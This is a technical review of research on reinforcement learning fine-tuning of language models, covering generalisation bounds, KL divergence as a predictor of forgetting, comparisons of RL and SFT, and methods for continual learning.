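Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate PAC-Bayes bounds for a 4-billion-parameter language model. They assume that training prompts and new prompts come from the same distribution, and treat each possible change to the base model's weights as a candidate.

Their first difficulty was that the same policy can answer a prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. They handled this with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from a fixed distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Each token has the same chance of being picked as it would if sampled directly from the model's probabilities. The random numbers don't depend on the model, so the response becomes a deterministic function of the prompt, the random numbers and the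 weight update. The gap then splits into two errors, one from having finitely many prompts and one from sampling finitely many responses to each.

The complexity term is C, the number of bits needed to describe the weight update. The prior gives shorter descriptions more probability, and choosing a single update costs at most C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C nats. For rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward on new prompts is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured reward minus

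(1 + 1/√n) · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(3/δ)) / (2m) ) + √( ln(3/δ) / (2m₀) )

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of responses per prompt, and the last term accounts for measuring the reward on a random subset of m₀ prompts. Zhu and colleagues used 4,096 prompts with 64 responses each.

An ordinary RL update takes far too many bits to describe, so the training had two stages. In the first, RL without a KL penalty produced a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B. In the second, a student with only 3,984 trainable parameters learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own responses. Each of those parameters was then rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

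The last column of the table applies the formula with δ = 0.05.

| Domain | Prompts in training set | Description of update (bits) | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

Zhu and colleagues report guaranteed accuracies 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The largest improvement was in text-to-SQL (turning a question into a database query), where the guarantee was 56%, the student scored 64% and the base model scored 4%. The task required a strict answer format, so much of that improvement may come from learning the format.

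The mathematics update accounts for about 5,370 nats, and the bound remains useful only because the dataset is large. With the 7,500 problems that Shah and colleagues used, the first term alone would allow a gap of 0.67.

The large datasets also make the result weaker evidence about RL. Each stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the two stages together used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. The rest could have been an ordinary test set. For a model chosen without looking at the test problems, the paper's formula allows an error of only 0.024 with 4,096 problems and 64 responses to each. The compression bound is much looser, but it doesn't require setting any problems aside. That matters more when data is scarce, though the bound is also most likely to be vacuous then.

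### Prompts from another distribution

The guarantee no longer applies if the new prompts come from a different distribution. Zhu and colleagues' extension requires a sample of prompts from the new distribution, a verifier that can score responses to them, and a model chosen without using that sample. C then no longer appears in the formula, and the allowed error depends only on the sample size and δ. This is a guarantee for a held-out test, and it would be the same for a policy at any distance from the base model.

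When each student was tested on the other three domains, nine of the twelve guarantees were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student transferred best, with a guarantee 25.9 points above the base model on general knowledge. The text-to-SQL student had the worst result, 4 points below the base model on mathematics. The two students' updates had nearly the same description length, 7,726 and 7,987 bits, so the complexity term did not indicate this difference in transfer.

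Verma and colleagues instead add a penalty for the change of tasks, equal to the largest difference in performance between the two task distributions for any policy under consideration. Because this maximum is taken over all those policies, the penalty is the same for a policy that stays close to the pretrained model as for one that moves far away.

### Comparing two models by their bounds

An upper limit on the gap doesn't show which of two models has the smaller gap. With 7,500 prompts, a model at 100 nats could have a gap of 0.05, within its limit of 0.085, and one at 1,000 nats could have a gap of 0.01, within its limit of 0.26. Such differences are hard to detect with these bounds, since Chen and colleagues found that even training on the test questions improved RL models' accuracy on mathematics by only about a point.

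A model can have a small generalisation gap and still perform poorly. The base model has a KL of zero and has never seen the training prompts, so it has almost no gap, but it may solve few problems. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was more accurate than the student, but its update was so long that its guarantee would be far below zero. Choosing the model with the better guarantee would therefore have meant choosing the student.

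A bound can show that one model is better than another if the first model's guaranteed minimum performance is higher than the second model's performance. Zhu and colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that the student was better than the base model on new prompts from the same distribution.

Looser bounds may not even distinguish an easy task from a hard one. Bazinet and colleagues calculated one existing type of bound for two image classifiers. The upper bound on the error rate was 87% for handwritten digits and 91% for small photographs, while the measured error rates were 0.5% and 5.8%. They also cite evidence that bounds based on the size of a network's weights are sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, in which case ranking models by these bounds would favour those that generalise worse.

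## KL on a new task as a predictor of forgetting

A policy can do well on new prompts from its training task and still lose abilities it had before fine-tuning. The strongest evidence for KL as a predictor concerns this forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the same models with RL and with SFT, and RL caused much less forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. Across both methods, forgetting tracked the forward KL, KL(base || policy), averaged over prompts from the new task.

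### Three language tasks and a robot

Most of the experiments started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a base model already fine-tuned as an assistant. Shenfeld and colleagues trained separate copies on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For RL, they used GRPO with no KL penalty and gave each response a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. SFT used the same prompts with written solutions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer.

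Six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks measured forgetting: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). In a fourth experiment, OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, learned to pick up a can in a simulator. The test of its earlier abilities was opening and closing drawers.

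A run that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing one RL run with one SFT run would be unfair. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT, most steeply in mathematics.

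*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with other models and tasks. On Countdown, SFT on a larger model's solutions raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 25.5 percentage points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by 0.5 points.

### A toy task with many correct answers

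RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for predictors of forgetting in a much smaller problem, ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. The output is correct if it has the same parity as the digit in the image, so any even digit is correct for an image of a 4. The researchers first trained the network on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

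The task has many perfect solutions at different distances from the base model. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the base model gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. A policy that names the five even digits equally often is always correct, and its KL(policy || base) is 0.11 nats. A policy that names only 0 and 4, equally often, and one that always names 0 are also always correct, but their KLs are 1.02 and 1.71 nats.

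RL rewards all three policies equally, but the policy SFT learns depends on its labels. In one set of SFT labels, every even digit was 0 and every odd digit was 1. In another, each even digit was randomly labelled 0 or 4, and each odd digit 1 or 5. Varying the learning rate and schedule, and counting checkpoints from partway through training, gave about 500 models for each method.

As with the language models, RL preserved more of the old task than SFT did with either set of labels. The two sets of labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But the RL models and both groups of SFT models fell on the same curve of forgetting against forward KL, measured on ParityMNIST images.

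### How well KL fits, compared with its rivals

A quadratic in forward KL had an R² of 0.96 on the toy task, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(base \|\| policy) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(policy \|\| base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
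| Weight change, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest effect in any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Squared distance between output distributions (L2) | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting best, but reverse KL was only slightly worse. This is useful because RL training logs normally record reverse KL. Changes in weights and activations were much worse predictors, even when the researchers scaled each weight by its importance for recognising clothes.

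"RL's Razor" also examines an earlier finding that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights, which might have explained why models trained with RL forget less. In the paper's experiments, this sparsity came from rounding. The 16-bit number format common in training is so coarse that adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. With 32-bit numbers, performance was the same, but the updates were no longer sparse.

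The table omits an obvious alternative predictor, the KL on the old task's prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this for everything a large model knows, but they could have measured it on the toy task.

For the language models, a quadratic in forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the fit's errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it isn't evidence of noise. The fit also pools RL models, which had low KL and little forgetting, with SFT models, which had more of both. Many quantities that differ between the two methods would fit such data fairly well.

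Across the 18 fine-tuned models in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between forgetting and forward KL on the new task was 0.52. Calculated separately for each task from the same published values, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and Countdown. The scale of KL differed greatly between tasks. The GRPO models forgot almost nothing whichever task they were trained on, but their KL was 35 and 71 on Countdown and less than 5 on the other tasks. KL therefore seems to be informative only when comparing models trained on the same task. Even then, most of the correlation comes from the difference between GRPO and SFT. Among six pairs of SFT models that differ only in which model wrote the solutions, the one with the higher KL forgot less in four pairs.

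### Is KL the cause?

ParityMNIST allowed a more direct test. Shenfeld and colleagues took the base model's probabilities for each image, removed the digits with the wrong parity, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This gives the distribution closest to the base model among those that always produce a correct label. They then ran SFT on labels drawn from it. If forgetting depends on KL and not on the training algorithm, SFT on these labels should cause less forgetting than RL, and it did. This result is more impressive than the R² because it reversed the usual ranking of the two methods.

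They also trained a network by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained one. The SFT network matched the RL network on both the new task and the old one, which again suggests that the final distribution matters more than how training reached it. In a third analysis, they compared individual training steps. Steps that caused a larger KL change in the outputs on ParityMNIST tended to point more in the direction that increases errors on FashionMNIST.

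These experiments are good evidence that the RL algorithm itself isn't special. They don't fully isolate KL, since labels near the base model also require a smaller change by other measures, such as total variation. All three experiments use the toy task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the second result in a similar way on language models. They saved the responses that GRPO generated during training and used them for SFT. The resulting models gained slightly less on the new task than the GRPO-trained models and forgot only slightly more.

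The first result is harder to reproduce with a language model. The nearest labels are the model's own responses with the wrong ones removed. *Retaining by Doing* includes SFT on almost exactly that, sampling five responses per prompt from the base model and keeping the correct ones. Yet Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained this way on MMLU questions, lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks and had a forward KL of 39.3. With GRPO, it lost 0.3 points and had a forward KL of 4.1.

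Heavy forgetting still went with a high KL, but training on labels from a distribution close to the base model did not keep the policy close to it. One likely reason is that five responses are a tiny sample of what a language model might write, and SFT pulls the policy towards those texts. The toy network has only ten possible answers, so its labels represent the distribution much better. Generating new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch greatly reduced the forgetting.

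### Why RL stays close

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways that could explain its smaller KL. It trains on the policy's own responses, and it reduces the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by testing two other methods on the chemistry questions. One trained only on the policy's own correct responses. The other, SimPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect responses written by other models. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like SFT in both forgetting and KL, so it was the source of the responses that mattered.

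An explicit KL penalty doesn't seem necessary either. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one, and when Chen, Razin and colleagues removed their penalty (β = 0.05), the balance between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, applied the idea to tasks with example solutions but no reward. They had the model respond without seeing the solution, then trained it to match the predictions it makes on that same response when shown the solution. The model forgot substantially less than with SFT.

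The theory in *RL's Razor* starts from rejection sampling, which means drawing responses from a model and throwing away the wrong ones. The resulting filtered distribution is also the one that the KL-penalised optimum approaches as β shrinks. If the base model is correct with probability p, then for any policy that is always correct,

KL(policy || base) = KL(policy || filtered) + ln(1/p)

This follows from the definition of KL, because the base model gives every correct response p times its filtered probability. The last term is the same for every policy with full reward, and the term before it is zero only for the filtered distribution, so the filtered distribution is the full-reward policy closest to the base model.

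Suppose a question has four possible answers. A and B are correct, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. C and D are wrong, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. The base model is then correct 40% of the time, and filtering divides 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.4.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL(policy \|\| base), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
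| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

All four policies earn a reward of 1, so the reward alone gives no reason to prefer the first, as Dymetman (2026) emphasises in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. SFT could lead to any of them, depending on the teacher's solutions. If the teacher writes B every time, SFT pulls the policy towards the most distant of the four.

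Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL without a KL penalty tends towards the nearest policy because of how it updates. They describe RL as a repeated cycle of two steps:

1. Filter the current policy's responses, which gives the nearest distribution with full reward.
2. Move the policy as close to that distribution as the network allows.

Their theorem states that this cycle converges to the policy with the smallest KL(policy || base) among those that the network can represent and that always succeed. It assumes a finite set of responses and a reward of 0 or 1. The representable policies must form an exponential family, which roughly means that averaging the log-probabilities of two of them and rescaling gives another. At least one of them must always succeed. The second step must be exact, or its errors over the whole of training must have a finite sum.

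### From the theorem to real training

The researchers acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form an exponential family. The proof's assumptions also conflict. It requires every policy in the family to give every response some probability, but such a policy is sometimes wrong, so it can approach full reward without ever reaching it. The theorem therefore makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

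The assumption about the second step is a bigger problem, because RL takes many small gradient steps and never completes the move to the filtered distribution. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) proved in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that under GRPO without a KL penalty, the more likely of two correct answers tends to become even more likely relative to the other. The policy samples it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

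The effect can be large. Suppose the policy in the four-answer example has one adjustable score per answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the success rate. When the policy reaches a 99% success rate, it answers A with probability 0.97 and B with probability 0.02, and its KL(policy || base) is 1.08 nats. The nearest policy with the same success rate answers A with probability 0.74 and B with probability 0.25, and its KL is 0.86 nats. Dymetman observed a similar collapse with a very weak KL penalty, even in a small model that could represent the filtered distribution.

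Still, 1.08 nats is less than half the distance from the base model to a policy that always answers B. RL strengthens the correct answers that the base model already favours, while SFT can strengthen any correct answer. This supports the claim that RL usually ends up closer to the base model than SFT on another model's solutions does, but not the claim that RL finds the closest policy.

The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the empirical law uses forward KL. The mismatch is less serious than it looks, because the same policy minimises both at any given success rate below 100%. That policy keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. But forward KL grows much faster as errors disappear, and is infinite at 100% success. If the nearest policy in the example improves from 99% to 99.9% correct, its reverse KL rises from 0.86 to 0.91 nats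 and its forward KL from 2.09 to 3.47.

A higher forward KL can therefore simply mean that a policy makes fewer mistakes on the new task, so comparisons are fairest between policies that are equally successful on it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law in its own theory, but only for policies matched in this way.

When the base model rarely succeeds, ln(1/p) is large, so even the nearest solution is far away. On the KL account, RL should cause more forgetting in such cases, and there is some evidence that it does. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that RL began to forget when they moved the target further from the policy's starting point. *CFA* (2026) reports that RL on four text-only models generally caused little forgetting, but more when the new task conflicted with what the model had learned. Training on arithmetic with swapped operator meanings lowered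 one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to 13.8%.

### What the law covers

The law predicts retention of earlier abilities from forward KL on new-task prompts. It does not cover success on unseen problems from the new task or transfer to other tasks.

Within that scope, the law would let a developer estimate forgetting from the new task's prompts alone, without collecting tests for everything the model could do before. The developer would have to sample responses from the base model, because the law uses the forward KL and samples from RL training estimate the reverse KL.

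Shenfeld and colleagues studied toy networks and moderately sized models, and say that the relationship between KL and forgetting is unknown for the largest models and for more varied kinds of generation. They repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which forgot in much the same way as the 3-billion-parameter one, but did not repeat the RL runs at those sizes. They also did not test RL that learns from responses generated by older versions of the policy, as large asynchronous training systems do.

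They also can't explain why a larger KL on the new task should damage old abilities. They suggest that new learning may interfere with the model's internal representations, or that the network may have limited capacity. In one comparison of models with similar new-task accuracy, they measured how closely each fine-tuned model matched the base model in which Wikipedia paragraphs it treated as similar. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the base model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. So SFT had changed more than the format of the answers, but this doesn't explain how a change on the new task leads to changes elsewhere.

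Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They identified the heads the base model relied on for chemistry questions. After fine-tuning on science questions, the RL model still used about 68% of them and the SFT model 52%. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities. But because the heads were chosen for their role in chemistry, the result doesn't show that losing them caused the forgetting on other tasks.

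Any such explanation has to connect the model's behaviour on the new task's prompts to its behaviour on the old tasks' prompts through the shared weights, and this connection may be weak when the prompts have little in common. Some later experiments contradict the law. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that KL on the new task can predict forgetting only when the new and old tasks are similar enough.

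## Forgetting when KL is measured on the wrong prompts

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in succession and found that RL caused considerable forgetting with or without a KL penalty. They attribute this to computing the penalty on the new task's prompts. The forgetting law of Shenfeld and colleagues uses KL on those same prompts to predict losses on old tasks, so one might have expected the penalty to protect old abilities.

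### Five recent tasks in sequence

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had overstated RL's resistance to forgetting. One study had tested RL on datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model might have seen them in pretraining. Another had used a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, MRCL, from newer and more varied datasets.

| Order | Task | What the model has to do | Released | Training examples |
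|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MedBookVQA | Recognise symptoms and operations in medical images | June 2025 | 1,400 |
| 2 | Navigation | Find the shortest path across a grid | October 2025 | 1,500 |
| 3 | We-Math2.0 | Solve geometry problems with diagrams | August 2025 | 5,300 |
| 4 | Puzzle | Solve jigsaws and similar visual puzzles | October 2025 | 6,000 |
| 5 | FinMME | Answer questions about financial charts | May 2025 | 8,000 |

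Besides release dates, they considered how well the untrained model did (a low score leaves room to learn) and how improbable the correct answers were under the model. To measure the latter, they gave a frozen Qwen3-VL-4B each question with its correct answer and averaged −ln(probability) over the answer's tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. The averages were generally higher for MRCL than for the benchmark of older datasets. This is only indirect evidence of unfamiliarity, because the model had to predict the answers without any working and could give the right path a low probability even if it had seen thousands of similar grids.

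The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the tasks in this order, for 300 to 600 steps each, and never returned to an earlier task's data.

### Losses with and without the penalty

The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, measured first on each task just after the model had trained on it, then on all five at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates using the probability of the whole response instead of each token. CPO is the remedy Luo and colleagues propose.

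| Training | 4B, just after each task | 4B, at the end | 2B, just after each task | 2B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 57.5% | 35.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 55.9% | 44.3% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 58.7% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 49.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 53.8% |

No training follows the last task, so all the forgetting is on the first four. At 4 billion parameters, scores on those four fell by an average of 28 points with SFT and 14 with GRPO. RL caused less forgetting than SFT, as Shenfeld and colleagues had found, but 14 points is a large loss. The difference between SFT and RL may not come from the training method alone, because the SFT models were trained on and gave bare answers, while the RL models reasoned step by step.

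Navigation performance fell the most. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 20.8% of the grids before any training and 46.1% after GRPO on that task, but only 11.0% after it was then trained on geometry. Abilities the model had before the sequence also declined. With GRPO, its average on eleven other measures fell from 59.5% to 53.1%, even though its score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, rose from 56.9% to 65.1%.

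Luo and colleagues conclude that GRPO's KL penalty does not reduce forgetting and limits the learning of new tasks. The results for the 2-billion-parameter model support the second point, since it scored 25.9% on Navigation with the penalty and 54.8% without it.

The researchers' first point is too strong. The penalty did not prevent forgetting, but it reduced the losses on the first four tasks. The larger model lost an average of 8.2 points with the penalty and 13.6 without it, while the smaller model lost 8.1 with it and 14.5 without. The larger model also finished 3.7 points ahead of its unpenalised counterpart. The smaller one finished 2.0 points behind, and part of its lower loss reflects having learned less. Its Navigation score had reached only 25.9%, and it fell to 4.4%, a loss of about five-sixths. The researchers tried only one coefficient, so the results don't show whether a weaker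 penalty would have balanced learning and forgetting better.

### A bound that uses the earlier task's prompts

They attribute the problem to the penalty averaging KL over the current task's prompts, when forgetting depends on how the policy's responses to earlier tasks' prompts have changed. A short derivation connects KL on those earlier prompts to forgetting.

Take one prompt from an earlier task. Let "old" be the policy at the end of that task and "current" the policy now, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The expected reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), so

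change in expected reward ≤ B · √( KL(old || current) / 2 )

An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the same limit holds when both the reward and the KL are averages over the earlier task's prompts. By the chain rule, the sequence KL is the sum of the token-level KLs. If H is the maximum response length and KL is now the average per token over those H positions, then

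change in average reward ≤ B · √( H · KL / 2 )

This is a forward KL, because the responses are sampled from the old policy. With B = 1, H = 1,000 and a per-token KL of 0.0001 nats, the sequence KL is 0.1 nats and the limit is √0.05, or about 0.22, so accuracy on the earlier task can have fallen by at most about 22 percentage points.

The guarantee weakens quickly as KL rises. At 0.002 nats per token, it allows a change of 1, the largest possible. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 points requires a per-token KL of at most 0.000005 nats. A policy can exceed these values without forgetting anything, for example by rephrasing every correct answer.

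KL on the current prompts gives a similar guarantee only if the two sets of prompts overlap. If one in 20 current prompts is drawn at random from the earlier task, the average KL on the earlier task's prompts is at most 20 times the average on the current ones. Without overlap, there is no such bound, because the policy could match its predecessor on every geometry problem and still answer every navigation problem differently.

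Luo and colleagues measured drift on prompts from earlier tasks. Models trained with CPO drifted much less than those trained with GSPO, and also forgot less. This is consistent with their diagnosis but doesn't establish it. A direct test would apply the same KL penalty to current prompts in one run and to earlier prompts in another. They didn't run this test because they wanted a method that needs no old data.

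### Protecting weights, and penalising KL on other text

CPO approximates KL on earlier tasks without using their prompts. For small changes to the weights, that KL is roughly

½ · Σ Fₖ · (change in weight k)²

where Fₖ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old policy's outputs are to weight k. (This version leaves out interactions between weights.) Calculating Fₖ would require the old prompts, so CPO assumes that the weights that moved most during a task are the ones that matter most to it. After each task, it adds the 2.5% of weights that moved furthest to a protected list (10% for the smallest model), and it penalises changes to them from then on.

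At 4 billion parameters, scores on the first four tasks fell by only 3 points on average with CPO, compared with 18 for GSPO, the algorithm it builds on. The choice of weights matters, because when Luo and colleagues protected the same number of weights but chose them at random, final accuracy was 56.2%, hardly better than with GSPO. However, the 2-billion-parameter model lost 14 points with CPO, about as many as with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on the eleven other measures rose to 64.3%, but its score on RealworldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

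Two studies of SFT come closer to testing the choice of prompts. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) penalised forward KL on general text unrelated to the new task. Some of the text came from a pretraining collection, and the model generated the rest without a prompt. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Both kinds of text worked equally well. The penalty helped less with a tiny model that had used up its capacity in pretraining and could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English.

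*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) instead penalised reverse KL on the training responses themselves while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial or scientific questions. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring earlier abilities. Together, the two studies fit the diagnosis of Luo and colleagues, though they also differ in model, task and direction of KL.

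*CFA* casts doubt on the idea that a penalty needs the "right" prompts. It trained a separate model on each of three MRCL tasks. Every standard method it tested, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% of its original score on at least one benchmark. The paper's own method penalises changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens, and its worst loss was 9.1%. It measures those changes using the average embedding of the predicted next token (an embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token), not KL. With a moderate number of sequences, random tokens protected the model at least as well as a curated set of real examples.

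So it seems to be enough for the inputs to reveal the changes in the network that would damage the tasks at risk. They don't have to resemble those tasks. The paper's theory predicts an exception for abilities closely related to the new task, which still require real examples.

### Learning from the policy's own responses

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues instead argue that RL usually forgets less than SFT because it learns from responses the current policy has just generated. But their GRPO runs also used a KL penalty and weighted responses by relative reward, so they removed the penalty and the weighting one at a time.

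The penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. To test the weighting, they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare responses within a group. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table lists the gain on the new task and then the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points.

| New task | SFT on another model's responses | REINFORCE | GRPO |
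|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but still forgot far less than SFT. Both RL algorithms train on the policy's own responses.

This is good evidence that the penalty doesn't explain RL's advantage over SFT on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that a penalty can't help, because there was almost no forgetting to prevent. GRPO's largest average loss was 3.4 points, for a Llama model trained on instruction following, which was the only combination where removing the penalty made a difference.

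Training a policy on its own responses also isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The RL models in MRCL were trained this way and still forgot. *CFA* includes a version of the toy experiment with handwritten digits and clothing in which GRPO lowered accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. That network had been trained only on clothing before RL, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' network had been trained on both tasks, so RL may preserve old abilities best when the model has already had some training on the new task.

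A policy can even forget problems from the task it is currently training on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For each test problem, they measured how far accuracy ended below its best earlier level. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, the average shortfall was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. They argue that problems the policy always solves stop contributing to its updates, so it can later forget how to solve them.

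Shen and colleagues also tried KL penalties with β = 0.001 and 0.01 during RL. These did not consistently prevent forgetting, and where they helped, they limited improvement. A likely reason is that the reference model was frozen before RL, so it lacks whatever the policy learns during RL. A penalty that pulls the policy back towards that model can't protect those new abilities. The choice of prompts can't be the reason, because the policy was forgetting problems of the kind it was training on. Mixing earlier successful responses back into training worked better than the penalties.

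### Safety and helpfulness after further fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how later fine-tuning for another purpose affects a model's safety training. They used RL to train five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to respond safely to harmful requests and helpfully to harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models without a KL penalty on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and whether all the weights could change.

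Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, though they fell less in larger models. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all of the models. A second experiment, with 48 fine-tuning settings for a Mistral model, found the same threshold.

This supports KL as a warning sign, but which version of the forgetting argument it supports depends on the prompts used to measure KL. In the paper's theory, KL and reward are averaged over the same prompts, but its main text doesn't specify the prompts used for the plotted KL values. If KL was measured on the safety prompts, the result shows that drift on a task is associated with losses on that task, as Luo and colleagues argue. If it was measured on mathematics problems, the result supports the forgetting law. A higher learning rate and more training also raise KL, so the plots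 can't show that KL itself caused the damage.

Sabbaghi and colleagues' main contribution is FRPO, a training method that makes a given amount of drift less harmful. If a policy's rewards have standard deviation σ, the average reward of the worst policy within K nats of it is roughly σ√(2K) lower, which mirrors Aouad and colleagues' limit on gains. FRPO reduces this possible loss by making rewards more uniform, which it does by giving more weight to low-reward responses during the first stage of training.

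Across the 48 settings, the Mistral model trained with FRPO kept more of its safety score than the one trained with GRPO, even at small KLs. The researchers also trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code. After the fine-tuning, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 73.0% to 42.3% for the GRPO model but only to 64.5% for the model trained with the best FRPO setting, and the two scored almost the same on programming. The amount of forgetting per nat of KL evidently depends on how the model was trained before fine-tuning, so a curve of forgetting against KL for one starting model may not hold for another.

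### KL as a predictor and KL as a penalty

The claim that measured KL predicts forgetting is easy to confuse with the claim that adding a KL penalty prevents it. The first means that, among models fine-tuned on the same task, those with a higher KL have usually forgotten more. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* conflates the two when it describes Shenfeld and colleagues as crediting RL's retention partly to the KL penalty. They used no penalty, and their law relates forgetting to measured KL.

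The first claim can be true even if the second is of little practical use. Suppose forgetting depends only on reverse KL on the new task's prompts, and the base model solves 10% of the new problems. Solving all of them requires a KL of at least 2.3 nats. If RL without a penalty solves them all at 3 nats, a penalty could lower the KL by at most 0.7 nats without reducing accuracy. Limiting the KL to 1 nat would reduce forgetting further, but the policy could then solve at most 69% of the problems. The 2-billion-parameter model in MRCL seems to show this kind of trade-off.

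For the same reason, the forgetting law isn't refuted when a KL penalty fails to prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues don't report KL on the current task's prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether runs with higher KL forgot more.

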